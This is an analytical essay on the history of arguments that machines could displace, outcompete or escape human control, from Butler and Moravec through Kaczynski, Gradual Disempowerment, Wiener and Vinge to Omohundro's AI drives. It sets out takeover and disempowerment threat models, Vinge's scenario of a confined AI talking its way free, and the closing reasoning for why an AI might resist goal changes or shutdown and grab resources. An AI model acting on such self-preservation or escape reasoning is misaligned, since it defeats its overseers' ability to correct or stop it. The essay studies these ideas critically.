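Samuel Butler, later famous as a novelist, left England to farm sheep in New Zealand, where he soon read Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*. *Babbage Meets Darwin*, a history of nineteenth-century ideas about machines and evolution, records that Butler published an anonymous newspaper dialogue for and against the theory in 1862. In June 1863 The Press printed his letter *Darwin Among the Machines*, which argued that machines were evolving too, and much faster than animals. Butler argued that people acted as natural selection for machines by keeping the useful ones. Engineers were also giving machines increasing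 power to regulate themselves, and he thought this power would one day be to machines what intellect is to people. He wrote that we were creating our own successors and would eventually be the inferior race.

Butler expected people to survive. They would be to the machines what horses and dogs are to people, and would probably live better than before. The machines would treat people kindly because they would need people to build, feed and repair them, at least until machines could reproduce on their own. Butler found that hard to imagine, and joked about a fertile union between two steam engines.

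The letter ends by calling for the destruction of every machine. Butler added that if this is impossible, we are already slaves. That conclusion doesn't follow, because being unable to give up machines shows only that we depend on them. We depend on wheat in the same way, and few would say that it controls us.

In *Erewhon*, Butler (1872) expanded the letter into three chapters about a country that has destroyed most of its machinery for fear that machines would supplant people. Reviewers thought he was making fun of Darwin. He denied this in the preface to the second edition and hinted that his target was the "specious misuse of analogy" in another book, which he didn't name. Butler was the first to make this argument in detail, but he apparently meant it partly as an example of how a plausible comparison can mislead. The argument could still be right, but the comparison it relies on needs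 checking.

In a 1951 talk called "Intelligent Machinery, a Heretical Theory", Alan Turing argued that machines would soon outstrip us because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to one another. He concluded that we should expect them to take control at some stage, as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*. In a BBC broadcast that May, he compared this to the danger of being superseded by the pig or the rat, which he said worried nobody because those animals had lived beside us for ages without getting much cleverer. He thought the danger from machines was closer, and that if it came at all, it would almost certainly come within a thousand years. Turing was fond of irony, and scholars disagree about how seriously he meant all this. He did not explain how greater intelligence would give machines control.

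The historian George Dyson borrowed Butler's title for a 1997 book. In a line that Joy quotes, Dyson sided with nature against the machines but suspected that nature favored them.

### Moravec's marsupials

In a passage from *Robot* that Joy reproduces, Moravec claimed that species almost never survive an encounter with superior competitors. Ten million years ago, in his account, sea separated North and South America, and the southern continent had its own marsupial versions of rats, deer and tigers. Then the Isthmus of Panama rose and placental mammals came south. Their metabolisms, reproduction and nervous systems were only slightly better, but within a few thousand years they had eliminated almost all the marsupials. Moravec thought superior robots would surely do the same to people in a completely free market.

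The case is poor evidence that a slight advantage is enough to wipe out a competitor, because palaeontologists now give a more complicated account of it. Most of them date the land bridge to about three million years ago. Many of the southern animals, including the deer-like ones, were not marsupials, and the large marsupial-like predators seem to have mostly died out before their northern counterparts arrived. About a hundred species of opossum survive, and one has spread as far north as Canada.

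Moravec mentioned a better example in passing, the countless species that humans have wiped out. But humans had a large advantage over those animals, and mostly killed them off by hunting them or turning their habitat into farms. The loss of habitat to farming is closer to what Moravec feared from robots.

### How prices could squeeze people out

Moravec thought robots could displace people without attacking them. He expected robot industries to compete with one another for matter, energy and space, and "incidentally" to raise prices until people could not afford to live.

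This can happen even if the prices of food and manufactured goods plummet, as Moravec expected in his 1993 article. The price of bread covers labour and machinery as well as land and energy, and robots would make the labour cheaper but might make the land more expensive.

Suppose a woman has a fixed income of $20,000 a year. She spends $4,000 on land and energy, including what goes into her food and housing, and $14,000 on everything else. The price of land and energy then doubles every ten years, while the price of everything else halves.

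| Year | Land and energy | Everything else | Total | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $4,000 | $14,000 | $18,000 | $2,000 |
| 10 | $8,000 | $7,000 | $15,000 | $5,000 |
| 20 | $16,000 | $3,500 | $19,500 | $500 |
| 30 | $32,000 | $1,750 | $33,750 | –$13,750 |

Cheaper goods can never save her more than $14,000 a year, while the cost of land and energy can rise without limit. After ten years she is better off than before, and might reasonably think Moravec was wrong, but by year 30 she could not afford the land and energy she needs to survive, even if everything else were free.

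A rough calculation shows why robot companies might outbid her. The world has about 2,000 square metres of cropland per person, and sunlight averages around 200 watts per square metre over day and night. Solar panels covering half of this land and converting a fifth of the light would supply 40 kilowatts, enough to run and cool about thirty AI chips. The same land, used to grow food, gives one person about 120 watts.

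Solar developers in the United States already tend to pay landowners several times the rent that a crop would bring. Food is still affordable because the panels take up so little land, so whether it stays affordable depends on how much land the machines need in total. If they needed a thousandth of all farmland today, and their needs grew by 45% a year (the growth rate in Hanson's fully automated economy), they would need all of it in under nineteen years. More efficient machines would delay this, as would building in deserts or in space.

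Who buys the robots' products also matters. In the 1993 article, robot companies earn most of their income from human customers. If people were the only customers, companies would want land only to serve them. The rich could still price the poor out of land, but human spending could not price out the whole human race. That could happen only if robot companies bought from one another and expanded for their own sake.

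The woman in the example is also a tenant. If she owned the land and energy sources she used, her costs would fall to $1,750 by year 30. If she owned twice as much as she needed, she could rent out the rest for $32,000 a year. The price mechanism threatens people who live on a fixed income and own nothing that the machines need.

Moravec qualified this argument himself, in a passage Joy also quotes. We don't live in a completely free market, because governments collect taxes, and he thought taxes could support people "in high style" on the work of robots, perhaps for a long while. He meant his pension from birth to do this, but a pension fixed at $20,000 would fail in the third decade of the example. A tax on income from land and energy would work better. If people need 1% of all land and energy, a 1% tax on that income will pay for it at any price, because the cost and the revenue rise together.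 Protecting people could therefore be cheap, as long as they keep the power to tax.

Moravec wanted to keep that power by denying robots the vote and building the law into the software of robot companies. In the magazine profile *Superhumanism*, Platt asked him whether the companies would look for loopholes and cheat on their taxes, and Moravec proposed further rules to deal with rogue companies. When Platt objected that the system still seemed unstable, Moravec agreed and said everything would depend on how people designed it.

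He expected the protection to fail first in space. A company might go bankrupt on Earth and leave an unsupervised research station there, and its robots would become "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife". They would compete for materials and sunlight, and eventually spread back towards Earth. Elon University's *Superhumanism* page quotes his conclusion that humanity would probably not last long under these conditions.

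### Children, uploads and the people left behind

Moravec was cheerful about this because he thought of the machines as our offspring. In *Robot*, Moravec (1999) called them "children of our minds", which would learn our skills and share our values. He told Platt that robots would no more mean our extinction than a new generation of children means the extinction of the adults. In *Mind Children*, Moravec had argued that people already pass on a great deal through libraries and computers as well as genes. Once machines could maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, human culture could carry on without human bodies, so if culture is what matters, little would be lost. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) let readers choose whether to say that humanity would have produced a worthy successor or turned itself into something new.

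*Mind Children* appalled some readers. Platt reports that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum thought it as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*, and that Penrose twice used "horrific" in his review. These are reactions more than arguments, but the comparison with children has a serious flaw. Children outlive their parents because the parents grow old, not usually because the children make food too expensive for their parents or stop them from having more children.

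The comparison also depends on the machines keeping our values, which Moravec's own account of robots in space makes doubtful. In the 1993 article, these robots constantly redesign themselves, and those that fall behind are likely to be "eaten", with others absorbing their materials and useful ideas. Even their basic principles gradually evolve. Moravec expected decency to survive because a good reputation is valuable when everyone lives for a very long time. This gives robots a fair reason to deal honestly with one another, but a robot would lose little by mistreating people who had nothing to offer it.

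Kurzweil hoped that people would avoid displacement by merging with the machines or uploading themselves. Platt describes Moravec's version, in which a robot surgeon removes a conscious patient's brain layer by layer and simulates each layer, until the skull is empty and the mind runs on a computer. Moravec first made the underlying argument in high school, when he asked at what point you would stop being human if someone replaced your neurons one at a time with artificial parts that did the same job.

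A gradual change can be a real one even if no single neuron seems to make the difference, just as people go bald although losing a single hair never makes anyone bald. Moravec's stronger point is that each part does the same job as before, so the patient would behave as before and still claim to be herself. Whether she would still feel anything depends on the dispute with Searle. If the surgeon could copy her brain without destroying it, the original woman would still be on Earth and still have to pay for land and energy.

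When Joy raised all this over dinner with Danny Hillis, the co-founder of Thinking Machines, Hillis answered that the changes would come gradually and that people would get used to them. Kurzweil's book quotes him as saying he would take a silicon body if it let him live to 200. Moravec gave a similar answer to Joy in 2000 at a symposium, *Will spiritual robots replace humanity by 2100*, where he blamed the unease largely on fear of change, since we know how to live as we are but not what we would become. They may well be right about how people would feel, but people get used to losses as well as improvements, so their getting used to the change wouldn't show that it was good. Hillis was also talking about people who merge with machines, so his answer offers little comfort to those who can't afford to merge or don't want to.

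Joy thought it far more likely that a robotic existence would not be human in any sense we understand, and that the robots would in no sense be our children. He hardly argued for this, but Moravec's 1993 article gives him some unintended support. Under its proposal, people who wanted to become robots would have to give up their legal standing as humans, including their vote, their income and the right to live on Earth. In return they would get enough money to set up a home in space. Moravec thought unlimited robotic minds too dangerous to have around, even if they had once been people. Exile would be a strange way to treat them if they were still recognisably the same people.

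Uploading would not end the competition either. An upload would need energy and hardware, and would compete with minds designed for the work. To keep up, it would have to rewrite itself, becoming less and less like the original person. Uploads would therefore also need property or taxes to protect them, and the same protection could keep biological people alive.

### Do machines compete as species do?

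Probably the best reason to doubt the marsupial comparison is that people design machines to be useful, whereas nobody designed placental mammals to look after marsupials. Butler recognized this in 1863, and his account makes machines look more like sheepdogs than an invading species. Moravec pointed out that enslaving a person takes force because people inherit other desires, whereas engineers could build a robot to enjoy serving. He compared such robots to worker ants and self-sacrificing mothers.

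Robots' obedience to their owners is less reassuring when companies compete. At the symposium Moravec recalled an American business slogan from the late 1980s, "automate, emigrate, or evaporate". Manufacturers that kept expensive workers lost business to those that didn't, though nobody had planned this for the industry as a whole. In the same way, robots that each obeyed their owner perfectly could together price out everyone who owned nothing.

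Another difference is that people will own almost everything when the competition begins, whereas marsupials owned nothing. But the law protects owners only while somebody enforces it. Butler's sheep run was in Canterbury, most of which the British Crown had bought in 1848 from Ngāi Tahu, a Māori tribe, for £2,000. The Crown promised to set aside adequate land for the tribe but largely failed to, and it did not apologise until 1998. The purchase looked legal, but it dispossessed Ngāi Tahu because the buyers controlled the courts and the government.

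Hanson argues, more hopefully, that machines would need laws to settle disputes among themselves, so they would have a reason not to undermine those laws by robbing people. The argument works best if machines and people live under the same laws and the machines can't easily agree to make an exception.

Trade helps only people who have something to sell. Economists might add that a trader, unlike a predator, loses business by destroying a customer, but the marsupials in Moravec's story lost to competitors as well as predators. If a machine can do a woman's work for $3,125 a year, her wages won't cover even $4,000 for land and energy. Horses were in this position when tractors and cars arrived. The United States had about 26 million horses and mules around 1915 and about 3 million by 1960, because most were no longer worth the cost of feeding them. Butler's comparison of people with horses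 is therefore less comforting than he intended, although people, unlike horses, can own land and vote.

The biophysicist Gregory Stock makes a version of Butler's argument about mutual dependence in *We're the best servants anyone could dream of!* (2026), an extract from a book on AI. He rejects the idea that superintelligent machines would want to get rid of people. He argues that people live in a thin, wet layer on the surface of the Earth, while machines would do better in the cold vacuum of space, so the two have little to compete for. He also argues that people are very useful to AI. If a cunning AI wanted servants, Stock writes, it would have them build power stations and chip factories and mine rare earths, which people are already doing.

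Space is a weaker reason for confidence than Stock suggests. Computers are hard to cool in a vacuum, with no air or water to carry heat away, and for now AI runs in data centres on Earth that compete with other users for electricity. His point about usefulness is stronger for now, because at the end of 2026 mines, power stations and chip factories still need people, and general-purpose robots are far from replacing them. But Stock imagines people spending the next hundred years training robots to do everything that humans now do, after which the machines would no longer need people.

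## Drift into dependence and rule by an elite

Stock's optimism depends on machines needing people. Theodore Kaczynski, a mathematician who became a terrorist, wrote the best-known early argument about the consequences of human dependence on machines.

Kaczynski had taught at Berkeley before he began a 17-year bombing campaign against people he associated with modern technology. His bombs killed three people and wounded many others, including the computer scientist David Gelernter, a friend of Joy's. In 1995 he offered to stop if a major newspaper printed his manifesto. The Washington Post (1995) printed it that September after deciding jointly with The New York Times to do so. His brother recognised the ideas and led the police to him.

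Kurzweil reprinted three paragraphs of the manifesto in *The Age of Spiritual Machines* and named Kaczynski as their author only on the next page. He added that he was glad Kaczynski was behind bars. Joy read the passage there before learning who wrote it, and he began handing the book to friends to watch them make the same discovery. Joy called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, and felt that he could easily have been the next target. But he saw some merit in the reasoning of this one passage and felt he had to confront it.

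The reprinted passage stops before Kaczynski's conclusion. In the manifesto's next few paragraphs, he argues that even if AI fails, machines will take over the simpler jobs and leave a growing surplus of less able workers. He also considers a future in which people keep busy shining each other's shoes and waiting on each other's tables, which he finds contemptible. He concludes that it would be better to "dump the whole stinking system". The passage Joy quoted does little to support this conclusion. Kaczynski accepted that people would have to live as peasants, herdsmen, fishermen or hunters, and the world could not have fed its 5.7 billion people that way. A person can therefore take his argument about machines seriously and still think his remedy monstrous.

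The political theorist Langdon Winner had worried about drift before him, and included a section on "technological drift" in *Autonomous Technology* (1977).

### Letting the machines decide

The passage supposes that computer scientists have built machines that do everything better than people. Either the machines make all their own decisions or people stay in control. Kaczynski did not expect people to hand over power deliberately, or machines to seize it. He thought people might drift into dependence, and each step of the drift relies on an assumption:

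1. People let machines make some decisions because the results are better. This assumes that people can tell which results are better, and care more about them than about deciding for themselves.
2. As society grows more complex and machines more intelligent, people hand over more decisions. This assumes that they judge each handover separately and never stop to consider the total.
3. Eventually the decisions that keep society running become too complex for people to make intelligently. This assumes that nobody keeps the important systems simple enough to understand, even at some cost in efficiency.
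4. Switching the machines off would then amount to suicide, so people have to accept whatever the machines decide. This assumes that people have no simpler system in reserve, and can't replace the machines with others.

People could come to depend on machines even if the machines were not hostile and there were no intelligence explosion. Suppose an insurer's staff decide 1,000 claims a month and get 900 right, while a machine would get 950 right. Giving the machine the work prevents 50 mistakes a month. Ten years later, the staff are out of practice and would get only 700 right. Taking the work back would now cause 250 extra mistakes a month, although the machine is no better than before. If the insurer has grown to 20,000 claims a month, it also has far too few people to decide them.

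Supervision may not help much. If a supervisor is right 90% of the time and overrules the machine whenever she disagrees, the number of correct decisions falls back to 900. She improves on the machine only if she can recognise the cases it gets wrong.

Institutions can keep some ability to act without machines. The US Naval Academy resumed teaching navigation by the stars in 2015, after years of relying on satellites. The insurer could have its staff decide 50 of the original 1,000 claims each month, which would cause two or three extra mistakes and might keep their accuracy near 90%. This is a cheap way to preserve the skill, but a team that can handle 50 claims can't suddenly handle 1,000. A rival that skips this practice also saves the wages.

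People might also replace a bad machine with a better one, much as a household that can't live without electricity can change its supplier. This is probably the best answer to Kaczynski's last step. It works only if people can still judge which machine is better and the alternatives don't share the same faults.

Joy saw Kaczynski's passage as describing unintended consequences and compared it with the overuse of antibiotics. Each prescription may be sensible even though the total does harm, which is close to what Kaczynski described. But resistant bacteria make antibiotics less effective, which gives doctors a reason to cut back, while dependence on machines can grow even when everything is working well.

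Someone could reply that better decisions are worth the dependence. People rely on surgeons and water companies and are usually better off for it. Kaczynski did not show that machines would decide badly, and he thought it impossible to guess how they would behave. But a surgeon's patients can sue her or go to someone else, which is partly why they can trust her. A machine's good record while people could overrule it is weaker evidence about what it will do once they can't.

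### Control by a few

In Kaczynski's other case, people keep control of the machines. An ordinary man might control his own car or computer, but a tiny elite would control the large systems. Kaczynski thought this was already true in 1995. With intelligent machines, the elite would have better techniques for controlling everyone else and would no longer need their work.

He imagined three kinds of elite. A ruthless one might exterminate everybody else, and a humane one might use propaganda or biological techniques to reduce the birth rate until the rest died out. An elite of "soft-hearted liberals" would look after people's physical needs, give everyone a wholesome hobby and "treat" anyone who was dissatisfied. He thought people might be happy under this third elite but would have the status of domestic animals.

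The argument assumes that rulers look after people mainly because they need their labour. Governments already support many people who don't work, though these people often have working relatives who vote. The argument also assumes that the elite acts as one. Suppose the elite has 1,000 equally rich members, and keeping everyone else alive costs 1% of their combined income. It would be enough for 100 of them to give a tenth of their income. Extermination needs much wider agreement, because the ruthless members would have to stop the generous ones. Mass death therefore seems less likely than Kaczynski suggested, but the people kept alive by charity would still have no say in how the elite rules.

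Kaczynski's pessimism about rule by a liberal elite rests on what he called the "power process", the need to reach goals through one's own effort. He thought hobbies would satisfy this need only if people were altered biologically or psychologically. This is doubtful, since many retired people seem content with gardens and grandchildren. The loss of freedom is a more serious objection to such rule, and it doesn't depend on his psychological theory.

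His claim about better techniques of control is more convincing. Rulers have always needed soldiers and police, who can refuse orders. In August 1991, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup against Mikhail Gorbachev collapsed within days. An automated force that obeyed whoever controlled it would remove this check. Persuasion could also become more effective. In January 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, warned that AI companies could "brainwash" their huge numbers of users, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

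Some people in the industry share the worry about concentrated power. In CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, Amodei said he was "deeply uncomfortable" that a few companies and people were making the decisions about AI. According to Fortune (2026), the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio said in 2023 that control of the industry by a few companies was the "number two problem" after the risk to human existence.

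Kurzweil was more optimistic. When the computer scientist Jaron Lanier worried that the rich would get opportunities that others lacked, Kurzweil replied in Edge's *One Half an Argument* that the technology would soon spread beyond the rich as its value for money rapidly improved. According to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, made a related case in July 2026, arguing that if ordinary people had a "personal superintelligence" of their own, a few firms and states would be less able to control the future.

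Kaczynski's argument already allowed for cheap personal machines. Cheap AI could help people organise, start businesses and check what officials tell them, but owning a clever assistant might give them no more control over an automated army than owning a car gives them over the road network.

The elite might not stay in control either. If machines made better decisions than its members did, the elite would face the same temptation to let the machines decide, and might become as dependent as everybody else. Its machines might also have aims of their own and resist control.

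### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) developed a similar worry into an academic argument. Its survey of related work goes back to a 2002 paper by Bostrom but discusses neither Kaczynski nor Joy. The paper also explains why institutions serve people at all, which Kaczynski mostly took for granted.

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why institutions serve people's interests. People steer institutions deliberately, for example by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. Institutions also need people to work, fight, pay taxes and spread ideas, so they can't neglect people too badly for too long. Kulveit and colleagues think this need may matter more than deliberate control, and is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it. AI that replaced people would weaken both people's control over institutions and institutions'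 need for people. Employers could ignore a strike, for example, if machines could do the strikers' work.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that a government that gets its money from AI companies has less reason to educate its citizens or listen to them. They compare such governments to "rentier states", which rely on income such as oil revenue and tend to be less answerable to their people.

One difficulty with Moravec's pension is that citizens would depend for their income on a government that no longer depended on them for revenue. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, because redistribution solves an economic problem by relying more on the government just as the government needs its citizens less.

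Norway has earned large sums from oil for about fifty years and is still a democracy, which suggests that this outcome isn't inevitable. But Norway has faced only a mild version of the problem, because it was a democracy before it found the oil, and it still taxes wages and needs its citizens to run the country.

Culture has a similar safeguard, because ideas have always needed people to spread them, and an idea that ruined the communities that held it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems wrote, selected and passed on most of what circulated, harmful ideas could outlast the damage they did. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot developed a moody and sometimes hostile personality called Sydney. Users posted its outbursts online, the posts entered the training data of later models, and other companies' models proved easy to push into the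 same behaviour. The harm was slight, but the behaviour spread partly because machines could readily reproduce it.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that influence between governments, markets and culture can do harm, in reply to the objection that the three keep one another in check. The tobacco industry, for instance, spent decades using its money to shape government policy and public attitudes. AI companies could likewise use their growing wealth to weaken the rules that protect human jobs, and then grow richer still.

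The outcome could be mild or severe. People might remain prosperous while their share of influence shrank, and the economy would look healthy by the usual measures. Or they might become unable to afford land and energy, as Moravec feared. Kulveit and colleagues think this loss of influence could plausibly end in human extinction, even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

The weakest part of their case is the claim that deliberate control would fail once institutions stopped needing people. Pensioners are among the most influential voters in many rich countries although most no longer work, which shows that people can keep political power without being economically useful. However, pensioners live among workers, who are often their children and expect to retire one day. An automated economy might have no group with both an interest in protecting everyone else and the economic power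 to do it.

Kulveit and colleagues propose measuring the loss of human influence, for example by tracking AI's share of the economy and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI makes. Governments could also require human oversight of critical decisions and tax AI revenue, and AI delegates could represent people's interests. But Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because companies and countries that ignored them would gain an advantage. They write that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the process.

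Gradual loss of control is hard to prevent partly because no single agent is responsible for it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies it as unintentional and the work of many agents. Making one AI system safer would therefore not be enough, and much of the protection would have to come from how society uses AI and provides for people's needs.

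### Would people resist?

In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) thinks that Kulveit and colleagues leave out most of what people do when they feel threatened. The feedback loops they describe only make matters worse, he argues, whereas real societies also contain loops that slow change. For example, English textile workers smashed machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers broke threshing machines in the 1830s, and Hollywood writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. Jedlička suspects that resistance could be stronger this time because many of the workers under threat are highly skilled and better able to organise.

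He also points out that people react to predictions. If enough customers believe a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. A prediction can also prevent what it describes, and a widely believed warning about drift might lead people to keep more control. Jedlička uses "social singularity" for an upheaval that people cause because they expect superhuman AI. It could happen before such AI exists.

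In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban the development of superintelligence, and in November protesters marched in London against extinction by AI, as Common Dreams reports. These legislators and protesters have noticed the danger, which is a good reason to doubt that people would slide quietly into dependence.

Resistance can fail, though. The machine-breakers did not stop the machines, and Jedlička accepts that their direct impact was often short-lived. He also expects a bloc of "AI-loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the industry, to defend it. Timing may be the biggest difficulty. Taking decisions back from the machines is easiest early on, when they are mostly doing good, but the harms that would anger most voters may come only after it has become hard.

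Jedlička also doubts that the outcome would be the same everywhere, because Europe, China and the United States have very different institutions. Europe's tradition of protecting workers, for example, might soften the shock. Kulveit and colleagues would answer that countries that limit AI may fall behind those that don't. These differences therefore help most if the cautious countries can stay rich and secure enough to keep their own rules.

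### The dispute of November 2026

On 25 November 2026, Axios reported that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would and should hand authority to superintelligent AI. According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, they thought people should do this safely instead of fighting to keep control. This is close to Kaczynski's prediction, except that they approved of the handover. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, called the idea a "silent consensus" and said it was extremely common among people who work on AI safety, though not all of them thought it was good.

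The case for a handover is strongest if people are going to give up control anyway, since a planned transfer could include tests and safeguards that a gradual drift would lack. But expecting a handover doesn't make it desirable, and people who think it inevitable may do less to prevent it.

Rival executives had already objected. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that people should not accept a "handover" of society to AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that curing cancer in exchange for all "agency and control and voice" would be "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*.

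Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will. In his reply, reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he compared rule by AI with autocracy, whose advocates have long claimed that it makes better or faster decisions than democracy. Amodei doubted this, but wrote that even if it were true, people should not give up self-determination for efficiency. Anyone who values self-government for its own sake can give the same answer to the claim that better decisions by machines justify depending on them.

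He also distinguished government by AI from the automation of particular tasks, such as driving a car, designing a cancer drug or writing software. He thought automating these tasks could save many lives, but that people might want to slow some uses to protect jobs, and might also want to limit AI's role in building its own successors.

The Straits Times reported his denial alongside some earlier remarks. He had told The New York Times in February that where lives and safety were at stake, "we really want to turn it over" to AI. In late 2024 he had predicted that AI systems would be leaders who ordered people around. These remarks don't clearly contradict his denial. The first can be read as a remark about tasks, and he could have made the second without wanting it to come true.

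The distinction fairly answers the charge that he wants AI to govern. It is a weaker answer to Kaczynski, who expected people to lose control by handing over tasks to machines. A government could keep all its formal authority and still be unable to overrule the systems that ran its power stations, hospitals and tax offices.

Anthropic disclosed that its AI model Claude wrote more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September. The company could probably still go back to writing code by hand, slowly and at great expense, because many of its engineers learned to program without AI. In ten years, it might have few people left who could write code that way.

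Amodei accused some rivals of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products. Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, made a similar complaint about Wang, who had not said that Meta would slow down or stop. A company that held back alone would probably lose customers to the others, so even executives who sincerely want people to stay in charge have a reason to keep automating.

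## Machines with goals of their own

People could gradually come to depend on machines that did only what their owners asked, but other early writers feared that a superhuman machine would have aims of its own and would not remain a tool. Vinge wrote in *The Coming Technological Singularity* that a machine like the one Good described would no more be humankind's "tool" than humans are the tools of rabbits, robins or chimpanzees. The comparison proves little by itself, because rabbits did not design humans or choose our goals. Wiener had already asked what could go wrong when people choose a machine's goals.

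### Wiener and the purpose put into the machine

*Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960), an article in the journal *Science*, argued against the comforting belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it. Its counterexample was a checkers (draughts) program at IBM. A simple checkers program gives every possible move a score, perhaps three points for each piece it would gain and one for each square it could move to next, and plays the move with the highest score. The IBM program also went back over past games and adjusted the points to fit the games that ended in wins. Its programmer had written this method of learning, but after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, the program could beat him with a strategy he had not chosen.

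Wiener thought people could eventually understand anything a machine did, but perhaps only long after the machine had finished. A driver who reacts too slowly hits the wall even though his brakes work. In the same way, the owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity might be bankrupted by a huge stock of unsaleable bottles before he learned he should have stopped six months earlier. If we can't interfere with a machine once it has started, Wiener wrote, we had better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really desire".

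Choosing the right purpose is hard. If the factory owner tells the machine to maximise bottles sold, it can sell them at a loss. If he tells it to maximise this year's profit, it can make the glass too thin and ruin next year's business. He can correct each instruction only after he has thought of how it might fail. Wiener's favourite comparison was W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a man wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory accident.

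His most serious example was a machine that learned to fight a nuclear war. It would have to practise on war games, because fighting enough real wars for it to learn from would probably wipe out humanity first. If the rules for winning the game left out something people cared about, the machine might win on points in a way that destroyed its own country.

These disasters happen only if the machine's purpose is badly chosen and nobody stops the machine in time. Most factory owners would notice a full warehouse within days and shut down the line. Wiener argued that they might not, because people are slow and lack information, but better instruments could partly fix both problems.

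Wiener came closer to the later worry about machines with their own goals in a remark about slavery. A slave owner wants a slave who is both intelligent and subservient, and Wiener thought that complete intelligence and complete subservience do not go together. He supposed that clever Greek slaves must often have dominated their Roman masters. But those slaves had wishes of their own before anyone enslaved them, and Wiener didn't explain how a machine would acquire wishes.

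### Vinge against Drexler

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler agreed with Vinge that superhuman machines were coming and could be dangerous. He thought engineers could confine the machines physically or build rules into them, so that people could examine and use their results safely. Vinge called this Good's ultraintelligent machine "with a dose of caution" and argued that neither precaution would work.

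Vinge argued against confinement by asking the reader to imagine being shut in a house, with only a narrow data link to masters outside who think a million times more slowly. Over some years of the prisoner's own time, he argued, the prisoner would surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set them free. If a master took ten minutes to read one answer, the prisoner would have nineteen years to plan the next. Vinge thought a mind that was merely fast would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time, but three weeks would still give it more than 50,000 years of thought.

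Thinking faster doesn't give the prisoner more information, though. If the masters have told the prisoner very little about themselves, nineteen years of thinking may not reveal much more. They can also limit what the prisoner tells them. Twenty yes-or-no answers can carry only about a million different messages, far fewer than a page of advice can. If the masters ask for a mathematical proof, a simple program can check it without anybody having to trust the prisoner.

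Confinement could therefore work better than Vinge thought, if the machine's owners accepted narrow answers. But a company that has spent billions on a machine will want it to write software, deal with customers and run experiments, which all require a wider connection to the outside world. By 2026 AI companies were selling agents that worked on customers' computers and the open internet, and they used strict confinement mainly for testing.

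Vinge thought that rules strict enough to make a machine safe would also make it clearly less able than machines without them, so competition would favour the dangerous ones. This is true only if customers gain more from the missing rules than they lose. Most would prefer an assistant that asks before it deletes their files, and the leading AI companies all train their models to refuse some requests without losing the market to less restricted rivals. But customers reward safety that they can see, and a rule that prevents one disaster in twenty years brings no visible benefit in most of those years. A company under pressure might well drop it.

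The best-known laws for robot behavior came from Isaac Asimov's fiction. His robots may not injure a human or let one come to harm through inaction. They must obey orders unless this would break the first law, and protect themselves unless this would break either of the other two. Vernor Vinge called such robots a wonderful dream. He imagined a willing slave a thousand times as capable as its owner, which could satisfy every safe wish ("whatever that means," he added) and still have 99.9% of its time free.

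Barrat, in *Our Final Invention*, pointed out that Asimov devised the laws to generate plots, and that they go wrong in his stories. In "Runaround", engineers on Mercury (Barrat puts them on Mars) send a robot to fetch a mineral from a dangerous place. They gave the order casually, so it has little force, and the robot's self-protection is unusually strong because it was expensive to build. The robot retreats from the danger when it nears the mineral and obeys the order again when it is further away, so it circles at the distance where the two balance. One of the engineers breaks the deadlock by putting himself in danger, which triggers the first law.

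Barrat also thought the laws were too vague to program, because nobody can define "injure" exactly, or even "human" once people have implants. A robot that doesn't know a substance is poisonous could obey an order to add it to someone's shampoo. Language models have weakened this objection, because they interpret vague words much as people do and can identify many poisons. But a machine may understand a rule and still not follow it.

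Vinge also recalled a "Meta-Golden Rule" that he attributed to Good, though he could no longer find the source. The rule was, roughly, to treat your inferiors as you would like your superiors to treat you. Most of his friends did not believe in it, because it is hard to say what the superior would gain.

### Why a chess machine might resist shutdown

Wiener and Vinge had assumed more than they showed about a machine's motives. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro tried to derive them. Omohundro (2008) argued in a conference paper, *The Basic AI Drives*, that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous without special precautions. The transcript of his talk, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), gives the reasoning in short form. It begins with any system that chooses the actions most likely to achieve its goal, whatever kind of software it runs:

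1. **Self-improvement.** A better algorithm would win more games in every future year, so rewriting its own program is one of the most useful things the chess robot can do.
2. **Self-knowledge.** A mistake in the rewriting could spoil all its future play. The robot therefore has reason to study its own workings and state its goals exactly before it changes anything.
3. **Consistency.** Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles for ever, paying for each journey. The robot gains by removing contradictions like this from its preferences.
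4. **Protecting its goals.** If a programmer tried to make it play checkers as well, it would play less chess. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) predicts that it would resist the change for this reason.
5. **Protecting itself.** A robot that someone has switched off wins no games.
6. **Acquiring resources.** More computers and energy would help it to play better or more often, and nothing in its goal tells it to care whom it harms in getting them.

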